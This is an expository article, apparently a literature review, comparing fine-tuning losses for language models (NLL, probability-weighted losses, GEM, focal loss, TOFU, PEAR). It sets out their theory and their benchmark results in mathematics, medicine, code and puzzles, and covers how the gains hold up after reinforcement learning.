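The gap nearly disappeared in medicine, where the average scores for NLL and $1 - p$ on ten benchmarks differed by at most 1.7 points for each of four models. NLL did better on the character puzzles, but the difference was large for only one model. After training on 40,000 puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of new ones with NLL and none with $1 - p$. The other three models solved only about 1 percent with NLL and none with $1 - p$.

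This failure occurs because the gradient for a token with a probability of 0.01 is a hundredth as large under $1 - p$ as under NLL, so the model hardly starts to learn. NLL raised Qwen2.5-7B's mean probability on the training tokens from 0.07 to 0.65. Training with $1 - p$ raised it only to 0.32, even though minimising $1 - p$ maximises the mean probability.

Other domains mostly fit the pattern. On programming, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was already strong, $1 - p$ averaged 77.8 percent and NLL averaged 74.7. In all seven low-resource languages, NLL did better for both models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, NLL averaged 16.1 and $1 - p$ averaged 11.5. In general instruction-following, the win rate of $1 - p$ against NLL rose with model size, from 41 percent at 3 billion parameters to 50 at 7 billion and 58 at 14 billion. The learning rate also fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over these three sizes, so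 size may not be the only reason.

The mean token probability is a practical guide to choosing a loss because developers can measure it beforehand. Li and colleagues warn that it can mislead when a model assigns high probability to falsehoods.

### How much of the gain is sharpening?

Part of the gain in mathematics may come from the researchers' choice to sample answers at a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens from the model's unmodified distribution. In long solutions, an occasional unlikely token can spoil the answer, so a loss that concentrates probability on the model's most probable tokens has an advantage. In the medical and puzzle tests, the researchers always took the most probable token, which removes this advantage.

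Xie and colleagues repeated the medical comparison at a temperature of 1.0. For Llama-3.2-3B, $1 - p$ led by 36.5 to 33.0, whereas NLL had been slightly ahead in Li and colleagues' test. For Llama-3.1-8B, NLL led by 47.4 to 38.6, but the learning rate was also higher than in the earlier test. Temperature is therefore only a partial explanation.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues also points to sharpening. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10% of tokens that the base model already predicted best, and this gave the strongest results for all three losses they tried. These tokens contain almost nothing new, so much of the improvement probably came from making the model produce its most likely solution more reliably. Sampling at a lower temperature could have the same effect. Testing the NLL models at several temperatures would show how much of the gap remains.

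### The price of an improper loss

As the three-answer example showed earlier, $1 - p$ is not a proper loss, because always giving the most common answer minimises it. Smaller values of $a$ have a milder version of the same effect. For $a$ below 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$p_i \propto q_i^{1/(1-a)}$$

If two answers have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39 at $a = 0.1$, and 0.69 and 0.31 at $a = 0.5$. From $a = 1$ upwards, it is lowest when the most common answer has a probability of 1. Because the minimum no longer matches the data, the theoretical reason to expect calibration after SFT disappears too. In *SED-SFT*, Chen and colleagues found that samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were, as expected, less varied after DFT than after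 NLL. Their overlap, measured by Self-BLEU, was 51.3 compared with 43.1.

Favouring the majority can help when the minority consists of mistakes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on science questions with four options. With clean labels, NLL reached 95.0 percent and $1 - p$ reached 93.4 percent. After they corrupted a small number of labels, NLL fell to 27.0 percent and $1 - p$ only to 91.6 percent. The size of NLL's fall is puzzling because, when only a small share of labels is wrong, the model that minimises NLL still gives the right answer the highest probability. The collapse probably reflects this particular training run rather than the loss's minimum.

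A low probability may mean that the target token is wrong, or that the model lacks the knowledge SFT is supposed to teach. Xie and colleagues object that probability weighting reduces the update in both cases. Their method, Target-SFT, keeps the weight $p$ on the observed token but puts the rest on a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher's. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score was 16.7 percent with NLL, 32.9 with probability weighting, 30.8 with ordinary distillation from the teacher and 38.1 with Target-SFT. Target-SFT had the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but the comparison with NLL is uneven because the teacher had already been through extensive post-training.

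### GEM and its simpler description

GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) is designed to produce more varied outputs than NLL. Li and colleagues introduced it in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* to address their two objections to NLL, described earlier. In its simplest form, each training step moves probability to the target only from the most probable token, and training stops once the target is the most probable.

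The practical version replaces this rule with a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

$$s_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

Li and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$. The loss is $-\log p_y + \sum_i s_i \log p_i$, with $s$ treated as a constant in the gradient. In the "game", one player chooses $s$ to favour tokens to which the model gives high probability, with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. The other trains the model to make the real data more probable relative to samples from $s$. The formula above gives the best $s$, so GEM needs no second network and takes about as much computation as NLL.

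The logit changes are the one-hot target minus $s$. In the earlier example, the model gave four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third was the target.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (target) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit with NLL | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Change in logit with GEM | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |

GEM takes more probability from the leading alternative and less from the unlikely one. GEM needs a negative term in Xie and colleagues' scheme because part of its loss pushes the model away from a distribution.

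Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has a simpler description. Dividing the logits $z$ by $\beta$ before the softmax produces exactly the distribution $s$. The cross-entropy of this temperature-scaled distribution, multiplied by $\beta$, is

$$-\beta \log s_y = -z_y + \beta \log \sum_j e^{z_j/\beta}$$

and its slope with respect to the logits is $s$ minus the one-hot target. For the GEM loss, the first term has slope $p - e_y$ and the second $s - p$, which add up to the same thing. GEM therefore fits the model's distribution at temperature 0.7 to the data by maximum likelihood.

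The ideal $s$ equals the data distribution $q$, so the model's distribution at temperature 1 is proportional to $q^{0.7}$, which is flatter than the data. For example, true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.725 and 0.275. GEM is therefore improper in the opposite direction from $1 - p$. A perfect NLL model sampled at temperature 1/0.7 (about 1.43) would produce the same distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko add that fine-tuning stops before either loss reaches its minimum, so in practice the GEM model differs from the NLL model sampled at that temperature.

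The equivalence also shows that GEM does not give training the natural stopping point that Li and colleagues wanted. When a context has only one observed continuation, the gradient with $\beta = 0.7$ is zero only when that token has all the probability, just as with NLL. But the gradient shrinks sooner with GEM. In a choice between two tokens, when the target has probability 0.9, the gradient's magnitude is 0.04 with GEM and 0.10 with NLL. GEM therefore leaves more probability on the alternatives after limited training.

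In the GEM paper's main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over UltraFeedback. The average entropy of the model's distribution was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with NLL, while the quality of single answers was nearly the same. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat responses, the win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher with GEM. On programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5 percent with GEM and 75.5 percent with NLL. Scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with NLL, and the weights of the model trained with GEM stayed closer to the base model's. Both effects may come from GEM's smaller updates on tokens the model already predicts well.

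### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where it helps models learn rare classes. It multiplies the NLL by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now an exponent, so it reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts well. DFT does the reverse. For a one-hot target, focal loss multiplies NLL's gradient by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, this factor is 1.22 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.03 for a token with probability 0.9. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule either.

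Klypa and Cherednichenko combined focal loss and GEM in a loss they call TOFU (Tempered Focal). TOFU multiplies GEM's gradient by $g(p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability before temperature scaling. Scaling makes small probabilities even smaller, so using the scaled value would give the hardest tokens too much weight.

On the story endings described earlier, TOFU restored most of the variety that NLL removed. Across six models, overlap between endings (Self-BLEU) was 22.3 to 24.8 after NLL and 10.8 to 12.7 after TOFU. Judged quality fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 5. For Mistral-12B, overlap was 11.4 for the base model, 16.8 with focal loss, 14.3 with GEM and 12.7 with TOFU.

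The mathematics results reveal a trade-off. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k, followed by the average success rate of single samples, both in percent.

| Benchmark | NLL | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8, 54.2 | 83.2, 59.0 | 86.0, 53.8 |
| Minerva Math | 30.9, 15.1 | 34.9, 15.1 | 38.6, 14.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.7, 60.1 | 76.2, 61.5 | 88.0, 46.8 |

TOFU had the best pass@k in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, but a lower average success rate than NLL in eight. A flatter distribution would be expected to have this effect, which is useful only if a program can pick out the correct sample. GEM does not fit this explanation. Flattening should raise pass@k and lower the average success rate, but on GSM8K, GEM's pass@k was lower than NLL's for all three models and its average success rate was higher. A loss's ideal solution evidently does not predict well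 how a model behaves when training stops far from that solution.

### Tuned baselines and better data

A new loss can look better than NLL because its developers chose poor settings for NLL. The learning rate is an obvious setting to check, since lower rates removed most of the forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, but it probably doesn't explain the gap in mathematics. Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates on one model per domain and saw little change between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA rate for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was 10⁻³, about 33 times the best rate for training all the weights. The best rate for training all the weights is therefore near 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Li and colleagues used.

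It is less certain that GEM causes less forgetting than NLL. Its advantage was 1.2 points in a comparison at a single learning rate, and NLL might have done as well at a lower rate.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two mathematics datasets. On the dataset Li and colleagues had used, $1 - p$ scored 37.3 and NLL scored 23.9. On 15,000 checked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, NLL scored 40.6 and $1 - p$ scored 32.2, so NLL on this dataset also did better than $1 - p$ on the first. Two smaller models, however, still did much better with $1 - p$ on the DeepSeek solutions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that using more varied prompts and worked reasoning, without changing the loss, closed much of the gap that other researchers had attributed to NLL.

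### After reinforcement learning

Many developers care about the model's accuracy after RL, and a loss's advantage after SFT may not last through RL. In *SED-SFT*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models with different losses, then applied the same RL training to every resulting model. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: after SFT | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B: after SFT | After RL |
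|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |

After RL, DFT's 11-point lead on the Qwen model disappeared, and on the Llama model it went from leading to trailing by nearly 5 points. Chen and colleagues think that DFT leaves the model too little variety to explore during RL. DFT may also have already produced some of the gains that RL would otherwise bring, because both concentrate probability on solutions that are already likely under the model. GEM preserved variety but still finished behind NLL, so variety alone was not enough. The remaining differences on the Qwen model are under a point and may be noise.

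Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader test on logic puzzles, comparing 19 models before and after identical RL. The SFT losses were NLL, several members of the $(1-p^a)/a$ family, losses that ignore likely or unlikely tokens, and NLL with KL penalties of four strengths. Gains seen after SFT often shrank, disappeared or reversed after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, NLL without the unlikely tokens gave the best score after SFT and the worst after RL. Pass@k and majority voting after SFT did not reliably predict the ranking after RL either, which weakens the case for choosing GEM or TOFU based on their pass@k.

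Stronger KL penalties kept the model closer to the base model, but the SFT gradients were then less aligned with the later RL gradients. A penalty that limits forgetting may therefore prepare the model poorly for RL.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different weight, called PEAR, that depends on what follows a token. Leaving aside a discount and limits on its size, the weight of token $t$ is

$$G_t = \prod_{j > t} \frac{p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{b(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

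where $b$ is the model that wrote the response. A token gets little weight if the model in training would be unlikely to continue as the response does, because RL will seldom visit that continuation. After RL, PEAR's average accuracy on mathematics was 4 to 6 points higher than NLL's for three Qwen models, and 25 points higher for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token by its own ratio instead, accuracy after RL was below NLL's for three of four model sizes.
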